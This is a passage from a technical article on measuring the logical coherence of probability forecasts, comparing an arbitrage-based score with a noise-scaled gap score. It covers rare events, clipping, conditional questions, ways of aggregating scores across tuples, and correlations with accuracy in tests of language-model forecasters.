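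The "but" tuple and the pair (0.5, 0.6) both have a gap of 0.1, but the tuple has three questions and an S of 0.57 instead of 0.49. Noise is therefore slightly more likely to produce this gap, and betting on it is slightly less profitable. This lowers V below its cut-off, while G stays just above its own. The two scores disagree only because of where the cut-offs are set, and a tester could remove the disagreement by raising the cut-off for G to 0.141.

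The scores disagree on the and-or tuple for another reason. The forecasts satisfy the condition exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.4, so the gap and G are both zero. But "A and B" cannot be more likely than "A or B", so an arbitrageur can profit by selling "A and B" and buying "A or B". V, as defined by the best guaranteed profit, is 0.041, and L is 0.1. The step-by-step method that Paleka and colleagues use to compute V would also miss this violation, because its determinant is already zero at the opening prices. A tester can catch such cases by running a separate consequence check on "A and B" and "A or B", or by solving for V with a general convex solver.

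### Rare events on a common scale

The two paraphrase tuples have almost the same gap, yet one fails under V and the other doesn't. The reason is clearer on a different scale. Let θ(p) be the angle whose sine is √p, measured in radians. It runs from 0 at a probability of 0% to 1.571 at 100%. For a paraphrase pair with forecasts a and b, the formula for V becomes

V = −2 log cos( θ(a) − θ(b) ).

V therefore depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are on this scale, and it reaches 0.01 when they are almost exactly 0.1 apart. The same formula works for a negation pair if we replace b with 1 − b.

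Probabilities of 50% and 60% are at 0.785 and 0.886 on the scale, a distance of 0.101, which is just over the limit. Probabilities of 0 and 1% are at 0 and 0.100, which is also just over the limit. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% are at 0.010 and 0.100, a distance of 0.090. This hundredfold disagreement is within the limit because the range from 0 to 1% takes up only about as much of the scale as the range from 50% to 60%.

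Statisticians use this scale because sampling noise is roughly the same size everywhere on it, except very close to the ends. With 400 runs, its standard deviation is about 0.025. G is therefore approximately a distance on the same scale, and its cut-off of 0.129 corresponds to a distance of about 0.091.

G² is no longer about twice V when one forecast is at or near zero. For two small probabilities a and b, V ≈ (√a − √b)² and G² ≈ (a − b)²/(a + b). If b is 0, both expressions equal a, so G² is about the same as V. For forecasts of 0 and 1%, G is then about 0.1, which is below its cut-off. The constant of 0.001 lowers G to 0.096, but the pair would pass even without it.

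This pass is reasonable under the null model behind G. With 400 runs per question, answers of 0% and 1% mean that the event happened in none of the runs for one wording and in four for the other. If the event is equally likely under both wordings and happens four times in total, all four will occur under the same wording one time in eight, so a noisy but coherent forecaster could easily give these answers. The same forecaster could not answer 0.01%, because that would mean 0.04 of a run.

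The next table shows how far apart each rule allows the answers to two wordings of one question to be. For each answer to the first wording, it gives the largest answer to the second that passes, to one decimal place.

| First answer | Largest second answer, under V | Largest second answer, under G |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

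G is slightly stricter in the first three rows, and V is stricter in the last. As the probabilities fall, both rules allow a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. A forecaster who answers 50% can answer up to about 59% when the question is reworded, whereas one who answers 1% can almost quadruple that answer. Any two answers below 0.9% pass under both rules, however large the ratio between them.

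### Certainty, rounding and clipping

V can be finite even when a forecast is exactly 0% or 100%. If one wording gets 0% and the other gets b, V is −log(1 − b). The forecaster gives away tickets on the first wording, so the arbitrageur can sell tickets on the second and cover them with the free ones. The profit is limited to what the arbitrageur can collect from these sales before the second price falls to zero. V is 0.01 if b is 1%, 0.69 if b is 50% and 4.6 if b is 99%.

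V becomes infinite when no possible outcome agrees with all the forecasts of 0% or 100%. This happens with forecasts of 100% for both an event and its negation, 0% and 100% for two wordings of the same question, or 0% for every candidate in a race that one of them must win. G stays finite, but its value then depends on the added constant. Lowering the constant from 0.001 to 0.0001 would raise the score for a flat contradiction on a pair from 31.6 to 100.

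Rounding to 0% or 100% can change a verdict even when the forecasts are close. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 99.6% under one wording of a question and 98% under another. V is 0.0062 and G is 0.102, so the pair passes under both rules. If the forecaster rounds 99.6% up to 100%, V rises to 0.020 and G to 0.139, and the pair fails under both.

Rounding to more decimal places reduces this problem. If a coherent forecaster rounds to a unit of u, and the two answers fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, V can be as large as about u near 0 or 1, but only about u² near even odds. For whole percentages, these values are 0.01 and 0.0001. For the four decimal places that Andrews and Sarkar ask for, the larger value is 0.0001, a hundredth of the tolerance.

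A common way to avoid infinite scores is to clip the forecasts, which means raising any below a lower limit to that limit and lowering any above an upper limit to that limit. The scores of the worst tuples then depend mostly on the tester's choice of limits. For answers of 0% and 100% to the same question, V is 3.2 with limits of 1% and 99%, 5.5 with 0.1% and 99.9%, and 7.8 with 0.01% and 99.99%. Each time the limits move ten times closer to 0% and 100%, V rises by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

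Clipping can also hide a disagreement or create one. With a limit of 1%, both paraphrase tuples in the table of worked cases become (0.01, 0.01) and score zero, which hides the disagreement. Clipping creates one if a forecaster gives one of ten candidates a 100% chance of winning and the rest 0%. These forecasts are coherent, but after clipping at 1% they are 99% for the favourite and 1% for each of the other nine, a total of 108%. V is then 0.040, four times the tolerance, and G is 0.25. A tester who clips should set the limit well below the precision of the answers and rescale forecasts that have to add up to 100%.

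The reversed divergence considered by Hess and Levine needs no clipping for paraphrase and negation pairs. It gives the answers 0% and 100% a score of 2 log 2 = 1.39 instead of infinity, and gives 0% and 1% a score of 0.0070. It treats forecasts as observed frequencies, as the null model behind G does, and an event with an observed frequency of zero can still happen. If forecasts are treated as ticket prices instead, a forecast of zero lets a trader take the ticket for free.

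### Why conditional questions split the scores

In the conditional tuple, the forecaster gives 10% to A, 50% to "B given A" and 2% to "A and B". The first two forecasts imply 5% for "A and B", so the gap is 0.03. The tuple passes on V, which is 0.0070, but fails on G, which is 0.140.

The arbitrageur's best move is to lower A to 8.3% and "B given A" from 50% to 38.4%, and to raise "A and B" to 3.2%. On an ordinary question, a correction from 50% to 38.4% would add 0.027 to V. Here it adds only 0.0023, because the bet on "B given A" is called off unless A happens, and the chance of A is 8.3%.

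The small-gap formula shows the effect on each score. Let a be the forecast for A, b the one for "B given A" and c the one for "A and B". Repeating the derivation of V with the divergence for the conditional question multiplied by a gives V ≈ δ²/(2S′), where

S′ = b²a(1 − a) + ab(1 − b) + c(1 − c).

The sum in G is the same as S′ except that its middle term has a² in place of a. When a is 10%, the middle term of S′ is therefore ten times as large. In this example, S′ is 0.067 and the sum in G is 0.045. This gives V a larger denominator, so its score is lower than G's.

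The difference arises because the null model assumes that the forecaster has as many runs for "B given A" as for any other question. If the forecaster can use only the runs in which A happens, the variance of that forecast is b(1 − b)/(an) instead of b(1 − b)/n. With this change, the middle term in G becomes ab(1 − b), as in V, and G² ≈ 2V holds again. The corrected G for this tuple is 0.115, which passes.

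The two scores disagree because the uncorrected G treats conditional forecasts as more precise than simulation would make them. A tester who thinks of the forecaster as running simulations should use the corrected G. The uncorrected G could still be appropriate for a language model that answers conditional questions directly, without simulation, if repeated answers show that its conditional forecasts are no noisier than its other forecasts.

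The disagreement is limited for small gaps, where S′ is at most twice the sum in G and V is therefore at least half the value given by G² ≈ 2V. V comes closest to half that value when both A and "B given A" are unlikely. At a = b = 50%, S′ is only 1.2 times the sum in G.

The expected evidence check, which has two conditional questions, behaves in the same way. In the earlier example, forecasts of 50% for B, and of 80% and 40% for A with and without B, imply 60% for A. If the forecaster gives 51% to A, the gap is 0.09. The tuple then passes on V, which is 0.0082, and fails on G, which is 0.144. Paleka and colleagues compute V for this check numerically, but the paraphrase formula gives the same value when applied to the stated 51% and the implied 60%. This is because the divergences for B and the two conditional questions add up to the divergence of a joint distribution over A and B, and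 the smallest divergence needed to change that distribution depends only on the new probability of A.

### Should errors near 0 and 1 count for more?

Like Paleka and colleagues, Hess and Levine see a reason to give extra weight to errors near certainty. Their reason is that this weighting resembles common ways of scoring forecasts, such as the logarithmic penalty.

Small differences in a small probability can change decisions when the stakes are high. A safety measure that costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $1,000,000 is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. A forecaster who answers 1% to one wording of the question and 0.01% to another recommends the measure in the first case but not in the second. An insurer who relied on the lower figure would charge $100 for a policy with an expected payout of $10,000 according to the higher one.

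But by this argument V and G give too little weight, since these two answers pass under both. The log-odds gap gives more. It is the difference between the log-odds of the two forecasts or, for a negation pair, the absolute value of the sum of their log-odds. It is 0.41 for 50% and 60%, 2.5 for the negation pair (0.89, 0.01), and 4.6 for 1% and 0.01%. When two forecasts are both close to p, the log-odds gap is about δ/(p(1 − p)), while G and the square root of V are proportional to δ/√(p(1 − p)). V and G are therefore halfway between the raw gap, which ignores p, and the log-odds gap.

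Suppose one answer to a question about a rare event is always 1.5 times the other. The log-odds gap stays near 0.41 however rare the event is. V is about a twentieth of the smaller probability, so it falls from 0.0005 to 0.000005 as that probability falls from 1% to 0.01%. An arbitrageur has good reason to accept this drop, because selling tickets that cost almost nothing brings in little money, but that reason doesn't apply to someone setting an insurance premium.

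One argument against giving extra weight to disagreements between extreme forecasts is that their last digits may mean very little. A language model that answers 1% may have no basis for preferring it to 0.3% or 2%, and its choice may depend on how many digits the prompt asks for. This problem affects the log-odds gap most, and the gap is infinite whenever exactly one of two answers to a question is 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues clip probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 before computing it. That suits a model that answers to two decimal places, since only answers of exactly 0 and 1 change. For a model that gives more digits, the same limits would reduce the hundredfold disagreement to zero and remove the main reason for using log-odds.

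Some testers prefer to give no extra weight to answers near zero. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) trains and evaluates a model that reconciles related forecasts, using a penalty for each violation. The penalty is the squared gap for negation pairs and for sets of events of which exactly one must happen. For chains of events in which each implies the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%, it is the raw size of the violation. These choices fit the paper's measure of accuracy, the Brier score, which is also based on squared error, and they keep a single answer near zero from dominating the training.

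An average squared gap does not show where on the probability scale the remaining errors are. Yuan and colleagues' method reduced this average on negation pairs from 0.047 to 0.005, or a typical gap of about 0.07. A gap of that size gives a V of 0.005 on (0.5, 0.572), which clearly passes, but 0.036 on (0.918, 0.01), which clearly fails.

Extreme answers can also make a forecaster look more coherent than it is. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained language models against an adversary that searched for Dutch books, using the fixed-stake profit. In the first version, half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed. But 7-billion-parameter models with near-zero incoherence were still almost completely confident on most questions. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of their apparent coherence reflects overconfidence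 rather than good calibration.

V and G give little protection against this. A model that gives a statement 99.9% and its negation 0.01% has a raw gap of 0.0009 and a V of 0.0005, although its two answers put the chance that the statement is false at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Only the log-odds gap is large, at 2.3. And if the model gives 99.9% and 0.1%, every score is zero whether or not the statement is true. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a careful forecaster when the forecasts are extreme than when they are near even odds.

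The right weight depends on the answers as well as the decision. For whole-percentage answers, G is safer than V near 0 and 1, because G does not count a single rounding step from 0% to 1% as a violation. For questions about rare disasters, neither is sensitive enough below 1%. A tester should ask for several more decimal places, repeat each question to check whether the extra digits are stable, and use the log-odds gap if they are.

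## Combining the scores of many tuples

A test usually covers hundreds of tuples, so the tester has to reduce their scores to one or two numbers. The choice of summary can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the score for each tuple.

### Three forecasters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each make forecasts for 100 negation pairs. Ana gives about 54.7% to each side of every pair, so the market-maker profit V is always 0.009. Ben is coherent on 95 pairs but gives about 70.3% to each side of the other five, where V is 0.18. Cara is coherent on 50 pairs but gives 50% to one side and 60% to the other on the remaining 50, where V is 0.0102.

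| Summary | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean V | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0051 |
| Mean G | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| Violation rate (V at least 0.01) | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Violation rate (G above 0.129) | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Median V | 0.009 | 0 | 0.0051 |
| 99th percentile of V | 0.009 | 0.18 | 0.0102 |
| Mean V without the five largest values | 0.009 | 0 | 0.0048 |

An arbitrageur who traded against every pair would make 90 cents each from Ana and Ben, and 51 cents from Cara. Cara is the most coherent by mean V, but she has by far the highest violation rate from V. Ana has no violations from V, but she has the highest mean G. Switching from V to G raises her violation rate to 100%, because 0.009 lies in the narrow band of values that pass V's cut-off but fail G's.

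Ben's five errors add as much to the mean of V as Ana's hundred because V grows with the square of the gap. His gap on those pairs is 0.41, about 4.3 times Ana's 0.095, and his V is 20 times hers. The mean of V therefore depends heavily on the worst tuples. The mean of G grows only in proportion to the gap, so Ben's is well below Ana's. The violation rate doesn't depend on the size of the gap once a tuple exceeds the threshold, so Ben's rate would be the same if he had given 99% to both sides of his five questions.

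Since G² is about twice V, a tester can compare the mean of G with the square root of twice the mean of V. If every tuple has the same score, the two numbers are about equal, as they are for Ana (both 0.134). For Ben they are 0.031 and 0.134, and a difference that large means a few tuples account for most of the profit.

These reversals also happen in real tests. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the written answers of Qwen3.8-27B had a larger average gap than Jev's, but the gap exceeded 0.1 less often. Under a looser cut-off, Qwen had more violations than Jev. It put a statement and its negation on the same side of 50% in 57 of 480 pairs, and Jev did so in 32.

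The mean and the rate can also move in opposite directions when someone tries to improve a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues revised GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by arbitraging each one against the model's forecast for the negation. After one round, the average V on the expected evidence check fell from 0.015 to 0.009, while the violation rate rose from 27% to 35%. On paraphrases, the average fell from 0.013 to 0.012 and the rate rose from 27% to 36%. Violations became smaller but more common, so whether the revision helped on these checks depends on whether the tester cares more about size or frequency.

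Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, reports a case like Ben's. Potash asks a model for the probability of an event, asks separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability, and measures the difference between the two results in log-odds. DeepSeek V4-Pro has a median difference of only 0.013 but a mean of 0.15, because it is exact on most items and far off on a few. It is the third most coherent of seven models by the mean, but the third least coherent by the root mean square (0.27), which gives large errors extra weight, as the mean of V does. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the root mean square covers a subset of items and excludes noise from rewording.

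### Medians, percentiles and trimmed means

The median describes a typical tuple, so it misses all of Ben's errors. It is also unstable for a forecaster like Cara. Her median V would drop to 0 if one more of her pairs were coherent, and rise to 0.0102 if one fewer were.

An upper percentile shows how bad the bad cases are, but it has the same problem at a different point. Ben's 99th percentile is 0.18, but his 95th is 0 or 0.18 depending on whether the tester's software takes the 95th or the 96th smallest value. Reporting several percentiles avoids this.

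A trimmed mean leaves out the largest scores, which makes sense if they reflect mistakes in the test. Language models write many of the questions in these tests, and a supposed negation may not be one. Paleka and colleagues have another model check each tuple and reject the faulty ones, but some could get through. Trimming also prevents one flat contradiction, where V is infinite, from making the whole average infinite. But it gives Ben a perfect score by discarding the only five pairs on which he is wrong, so reading the five worst tuples is better than dropping them unread.

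Another option is to average the amount by which V exceeds the tolerance. If trading on a tuple cost one cent, an arbitrageur would not trade with Ana, but would make 85 cents from Ben and about one cent from Cara. This average reflects the size of violations but excludes small ones, and it doesn't jump when a score crosses the tolerance.

### Profit as a common unit

Averaging scores across different checks makes sense only if a score of 0.05 means the same thing on each. Paleka and colleagues argue that it does for V, because every score is a profit.

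Profits in dollars can be added across tuples, but their size depends on the subsidy. At $1 per question, a tuple of four questions has twice the subsidy of a pair. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to one wording of a question and 60% to another, which makes V 0.0102. If the tester adds two more wordings and the forecaster again answers 50% and 60%, V doubles to 0.0203, although the disagreement is no larger.

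The choice matters for GPT-4o-mini's unrevised forecasts on questions drawn from news articles. The last column of the table shows the average V divided by the number of questions, which is the same as giving each tuple a total subsidy of $1.

| Check | Questions | Average V, $1 per question | Average V, $1 per tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained conditional | 4 | 0.084 | 0.021 |
| Conditional probability | 3 | 0.062 | 0.021 |
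| But | 3 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Negation | 2 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

With the first subsidy, the model looks more than twice as incoherent on chained conditionals as on negation, but with the second it looks only slightly more incoherent.

One reason to prefer $1 per question is that the same noise then produces the same average V in tuples of different sizes. The null model's forecaster simulates each question 400 times, so G² averages about 1/400. V is half of that, or 0.00125, on any linear equality check, whether the tuple has two questions or four. Dividing V by the number of questions would give larger tuples a lower score for the same noise. However, V per question better shows how much correction an average answer needs.

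Even with $1 at stake per question, noise adds the same average amount to V for each check only when each tuple imposes one equality. Four wordings of one question impose three equalities, since each additional wording must match the first, so noise alone produces an average V of about 0.00375. Noise adds at most half as much to V under an inequality as under an equality, because noise in the permitted direction creates no arbitrage. Although V measures every check in dollars, a tester still has to decide how much money to put at stake in each.

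### Adding scores or calculating them jointly

A tester can put all the questions into one calculation instead of scoring each tuple and adding the results. Andrews and Sarkar do this with the linear program for the fixed-stake profit L, which accounts for every logical relation among the events in the list.

Adding events never lowers L, because the arbitrageur can ignore the new ones and keep the old portfolio. If two sets of events are logically unrelated, meaning that any outcome of one can occur with any outcome of the other, the joint L is the larger of the two separate values, which is the swamping problem again. V avoids this problem by adding the corrections instead of taking the largest, so for unrelated sets the joint V is the sum of the separate values.

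An example from De Bona and Finger has two unrelated inconsistencies. The forecaster gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A", and 0.7 to B and 0.8 to "B and C". L is 0.05 for each inconsistency alone and for both together. V is 0.0102 for the first, 0.0135 for the second, and 0.0236 for both together.

As a result, the joint L tends to rise with the number of events even if the forecaster is no worse. Suppose L is 0.10 on a random tenth of unrelated pairs and 0.01 on the rest. Scored separately, the pairs have an average L of 0.019. If the tester scores ten pairs at a time, there is a 65% chance that at least one has an L of 0.10, and the average rises to 0.069. With fifty pairs at a time, it is almost 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar find this effect when they combine forecasts about two stocks. The joint score for each date is the larger of the two stocks' scores, so the average over dates rises even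 without questions that link the stocks. Comparing event sets of different sizes can therefore mislead, so they also compare linked and unlinked sets of the same size.

A joint calculation can find incoherence that separate scores miss. Suppose a forecaster answers four wordings of one question with 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62. Each neighbouring pair passes easily, with a V of about 0.0016, but the first and last answers fail, with a V of 0.0147. A tester who compares each wording only with the next would report no violations, no matter how long the chain is or how far apart its ends are.

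| What the tester scores | Total V |
|---|---|
| Two separate pairs: 0.50 with 0.54, and 0.58 with 0.62 | 0.0033 |
| The three neighbouring pairs | 0.0049 |
| All four wordings in one calculation | 0.0163 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.0327 |

If tuples share no questions, their scores never add up to more than the joint V. The nearest coherent forecast for the whole set is also coherent on each tuple, so it corrects each tuple at least as much as that tuple requires by itself. If tuples overlap, the sum can exceed the joint V, because each question gets a new $1 subsidy in every tuple that contains it. Here, each wording appears in three of the six pairs, and the pairs' scores add up to twice the joint V.

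The tolerance also has to change for a joint score. About 1% of the time, the null model's forecaster exceeds a V of 0.0083 with one equality and 0.0142 with three. The four wordings still fail, with a joint V of 0.0163, but a joint V of 0.012 would not be strong evidence of more than noise.

De Bona and Finger examine a proposed rule that the inconsistency of a whole set equals the sum of the inconsistencies of its parts, provided that no smallest inconsistent group is split between parts. Their proof about continuous measures rules this out too, although the rule seems natural. In the example from that proof, the forecasts are 51% for "A and B", 50% for "A but not B" and 80% for A. The only smallest inconsistent group is the first two forecasts, whose V is 0.0001, while V for all three together is 0.034. Searching for small contradictions and adding up their scores would therefore miss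 nearly all of the inconsistency.

A complete joint calculation is often impractical for ordinary forecasting questions because the number of outcomes grows quickly and the tester has to know every logical relation. Andrews and Sarkar know the relations because they build their events from ranges of stock returns. With hundreds of questions about politics and technology, a reasonable compromise is to score small tuples separately but calculate jointly wherever the relations are clear, such as among several wordings of one question.

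### Averaging answers before or after scoring

If the tester asks each question several times, averaging the scores can give a different result from scoring the average answers. Suppose a forecaster answers a negation pair with (0.5, 0.6) in one run and (0.5, 0.4) in another. V is 0.0102 in both runs, so the average score is 0.0102. But the average answer is (0.5, 0.5), which is coherent and has a V of zero.

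Andrews and Sarkar point out that L is convex, so the score of the average answer is never higher than the average of the scores. The same is true of V when the tuple has no conditional questions. They averaged up to five runs of GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five.

The violation rate doesn't follow this rule. If one run gives (0.5, 0.5) and another gives (0.5, 0.8), half the runs violate the check. The average answer, (0.5, 0.65), also violates it, so averaging first raises the violation rate from 50% to 100%, even though mean V falls from 0.053 to 0.023.

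Averaging forecasts from several runs can create incoherence when one of the questions is conditional. Suppose one run gives 10% to A, 10% to "B given A" and 1% to "A and B", while another gives 90%, 90% and 81%. Both runs are coherent. Their averages are 50%, 50% and 41%, but the first two imply 25% for "A and B", and V is 0.030. This happens because the average of the products generally differs from the product of the averages. A tester can avoid the problem by averaging the forecasts for A and for "A and B", then dividing the second average by the first to get "B given A", but the test then no longer covers the model's own answer to the conditional question.

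Potash averages the signed differences instead of the answers. A subset of items appears in three wordings. For each of these items, Potash averages the three differences and squares the result, then takes the mean of the squares over items. An average of three still includes a third of the variance from random variation between wordings, so Potash subtracts that amount. The square root of the remainder measures the incoherence that persists when the wording changes.

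GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean difference, 0.26, when Potash scores single answers. The persistent part is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, which suggests that averaging would help GLM much more. But the 95% intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini), so the evidence for a difference between the two models is weak.

### Weighting the checks

An overall score also depends on how much weight each check gets. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates for a conjunction check, in which "A and B" must not be more likely than A, and for a dose-response check, in which probabilities must move in one direction as a dose increases. Mistral Large violated the first on 10% of items and the second on 27.8%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 0% and 33.3%. If the two checks are weighted equally, Mistral has the higher combined rate, 18.9% against 16.7%. If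 they are weighted by their number of items, 50 for conjunction and 96 for dose-response, Sonnet has the slightly higher rate, 21.9% against 21.7%.

Even when every check has equal weight, those with larger scores have more influence on the average. The overall V that Paleka and colleagues report matches the plain average over their ten checks. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the ten (conditional, chained conditional and "but") make up two thirds of the total. After four rounds of revision based on negation, V on negation itself fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the overall V rose by about 50%, from 0.030 to 0.046. Without those three checks, the average fell slightly, from 0.014 to 0.013, so whether the model became more or less coherent overall depends on whether they are included.

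Several checks can also measure the same fault. Li and colleagues asked Jev about three labels, exactly one of which applied, and found that it overestimated the probability of single-label statements by 0.047 on average. This bias accounts for most of the average excess of 0.054 on negation pairs. The sum over the three labels includes the bias three times and so exceeds 1 by 0.141. Adding the negation score to the three-label score would therefore count the same bias repeatedly. When Li and colleagues described the complement as "Y or Z" instead of "not X", Jev underestimated its probability by 0.043 on average, so the two biases nearly cancelled and the average excess was 0.004.

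The right weights depend on the use. If a forecaster will mostly answer conditional questions, the checks on conditional probabilities should get the most weight. Otherwise, separate scores for each check are more useful than their average, because a reader can apply different weights to them but can't recover them from the average.

### Shared questions and confidence intervals

Most tests build many tuples from a smaller number of base questions. Paleka and colleagues made 2,000 tuples from 242 questions on forecasting platforms, so each question appears in at least eight tuples on average. If a model misunderstands one question, the error can affect every tuple that includes it. Treating the tuples as independent evidence therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

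Suppose the 2,000 tuples fall into 250 groups of eight, and the violations within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the violation rate is then 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times what it would be for independent tuples. If the rate is 20%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 percentage points on either side instead of 1.8. The tuples contain about as much information as 645 independent ones.

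A clustered bootstrap corrects for this. It repeatedly draws a new sample of groups with replacement, keeps each group's tuples together, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Li and colleagues resample whole items, each with its three negation pairs. Andrews and Sarkar resample dates, because two stocks on the same day are exposed to the same market news. When comparing two models, Li and colleagues also use the same resampled items for both, so that differences in item difficulty are not mistaken for differences between the models.

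Potash's intervals for persistent incoherence may be slightly too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples tests separately even though some items contribute two tests that share the same direct forecast. Groups can also overlap, since a tuple about "A and B" belongs with both A and B. When they do, the tester can resample the base questions and weight each tuple by the number of times its question is drawn, or by the product of the two counts if it has two questions.

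### Which tuples go into the total

A confidence interval applies only to the kind of tuple the tester chose. Adding 100 easy pairs that Ben passes would halve his mean V and violation rate but leave his total profit and joint L unchanged.

Paleka and colleagues try to avoid strange combinations, such as a question about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. For each check that combines base questions, they use a language model to rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, then keep the top 200. Their averages therefore apply to questions that someone might ask together. A model could do better or worse on unrelated questions, which the published scores don't cover.

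Potash keeps only items whose correct probabilities are between 10% and 90% and whose conditional probabilities differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15, in order to exclude items that a model could pass trivially. This makes the test more sensitive, but it also raises the average compared with a set that includes the easy cases.

The mix of tasks can affect the overall score more than the choice of model does. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a mean difference of 0.11 on Potash's verbal fault-diagnosis problems and 0.80 on verbal problems that combine several claims. Its overall figure of 0.37 depends on the proportion of each type in the sample. To predict performance in use, a tester should match those proportions to the questions users ask, or report the types separately.

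Other tests use tuples chosen to make the forecaster fail. Paleka and colleagues, for example, suggest training against an adversary that writes such tuples. If the adversary succeeds on 60% of its attempts, it has found real faults, but a user who asks ordinary questions might encounter them far less often.

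## What tests of language models show about the two kinds of score

Paleka and colleagues calculated both the market-maker profit V and the noise-scaled gap G for the same forecasts from 2024 models, and compared each score with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

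### Which score tracks accuracy better

The test covered 15 forecasters built from nine models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Six of the models were tested twice, once giving only a number and once reasoning first. For each of the ten checks, a forecaster answered 200 tuples based on questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 300 based on questions that a language model wrote from news articles. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 per check because of its cost. All the underlying questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

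Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than guessing (a Brier score above 0.25), such as Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, because including them would have unfairly helped their case. The table shows the correlations for the remaining forecasters. A positive number means the more incoherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | G, platform questions | V, platform questions | G, news questions | V, news questions |
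|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| And-or | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| And | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| But | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Conditional probability | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
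| Expected evidence | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

G has the higher correlation in 15 of the 20 comparisons on single checks, and also when all ten checks are combined. V does slightly better on the conditional and chained conditional checks in both sets of questions. The choice of check matters more than the choice of score, since the conditional check is a good guide to accuracy under either score, while the "or" and "and-or" checks are poor ones.

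These correlations are very uncertain because at most 14 forecasters remained. If they were a random sample of forecasters, the 95% interval for V on platform questions would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, and the interval for G from 0.58 to 0.95. The negative values on the news questions could easily be due to chance. The comparison between V and G is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest because both scores were tested on the same forecasters, but pairs of forecasters built from the same model are not independent. The results favour G but do not establish that it is better.

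Some of the correlation also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues checked this with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. These correlate with the Brier score at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. V's combined correlations are only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, so V may add little to an exam score as a measure of a model's forecasting.

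Outliers could explain why V does worse than G. A few tuples with large gaps can dominate a forecaster's average V, because V grows roughly with the square of the gap. V does worst relative to G on the "but" and expected evidence checks for the platform questions, where each average comes from only 200 tuples. The difference is smaller for the news questions, which have 300 tuples per check.

The averages for o1-mini give only limited support to the idea that outliers weaken V's correlation with accuracy. On the "or" check, its average G is 0.30. If every tuple had that score, V would average about 0.045, but it averages 0.11, so some tuples must be much worse than the rest. But on the expected evidence check, V averages 0.04, close to what it would be if every tuple had the average G of 0.27. If outliers weaken V's correlation on that check, they probably come from other forecasters. Paleka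 and colleagues released their forecasts, so anyone can test the idea by averaging the square root of V, which is roughly proportional to G. If outliers are the problem, this average should track accuracy about as well as G does.

### Violation rates under the two cut-offs

Testers usually count more violations with G than with V. The table shows both rates for o1-mini on platform questions and for GPT-4o with reasoning on questions that resolve in 2028.

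| Check | o1-mini, V | o1-mini, G | GPT-4o, V | GPT-4o, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 61% | 49% | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 61% | 37% | 38% |
| Consequence | 27% | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| And | 24% | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Or | 48% | 50% | 36% | 37% |
| And-or | 65% | 71% | 46% | 49% |
| But | 60% | 79% | 58% | 81% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 52% | 66% | 71% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 45% | 65% | 89% |
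| Expected evidence | 47% | 69% | 35% | 50% |

The first six checks have no conditional questions, and their rates differ by at most six points, about what one would expect from cut-offs that nearly match. The rates for the three checks with conditional questions differ by 5 to 24 points. This fits the earlier prediction that G would flag more of these tuples, because it assumes that a model estimates "B given A" as precisely as it estimates A. The fit isn't perfect, since o1-mini's rates for conditional probability on news questions differ by only four points (66% and 70%).

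The "but" check has no conditional questions, yet its rates differ by 19 points for o1-mini and 23 for GPT-4o. When gaps are small, a tuple fails under G alone only if its V is between about 0.0083 and 0.01. A fifth of the tuples would be a surprisingly large share for such a narrow range.

Round numbers may partly explain the difference. If a model answers in multiples of five percentage points, many of its gaps will be exactly 0.1. A gap of 0.1 always fails under both scores on a negation pair, but on a "but" tuple it often fails only under G, as in the earlier example of 20%, 20% and 50%. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the difference. An error in the numerical method that computes V for this check could also contribute, and someone could test this using the released forecasts.

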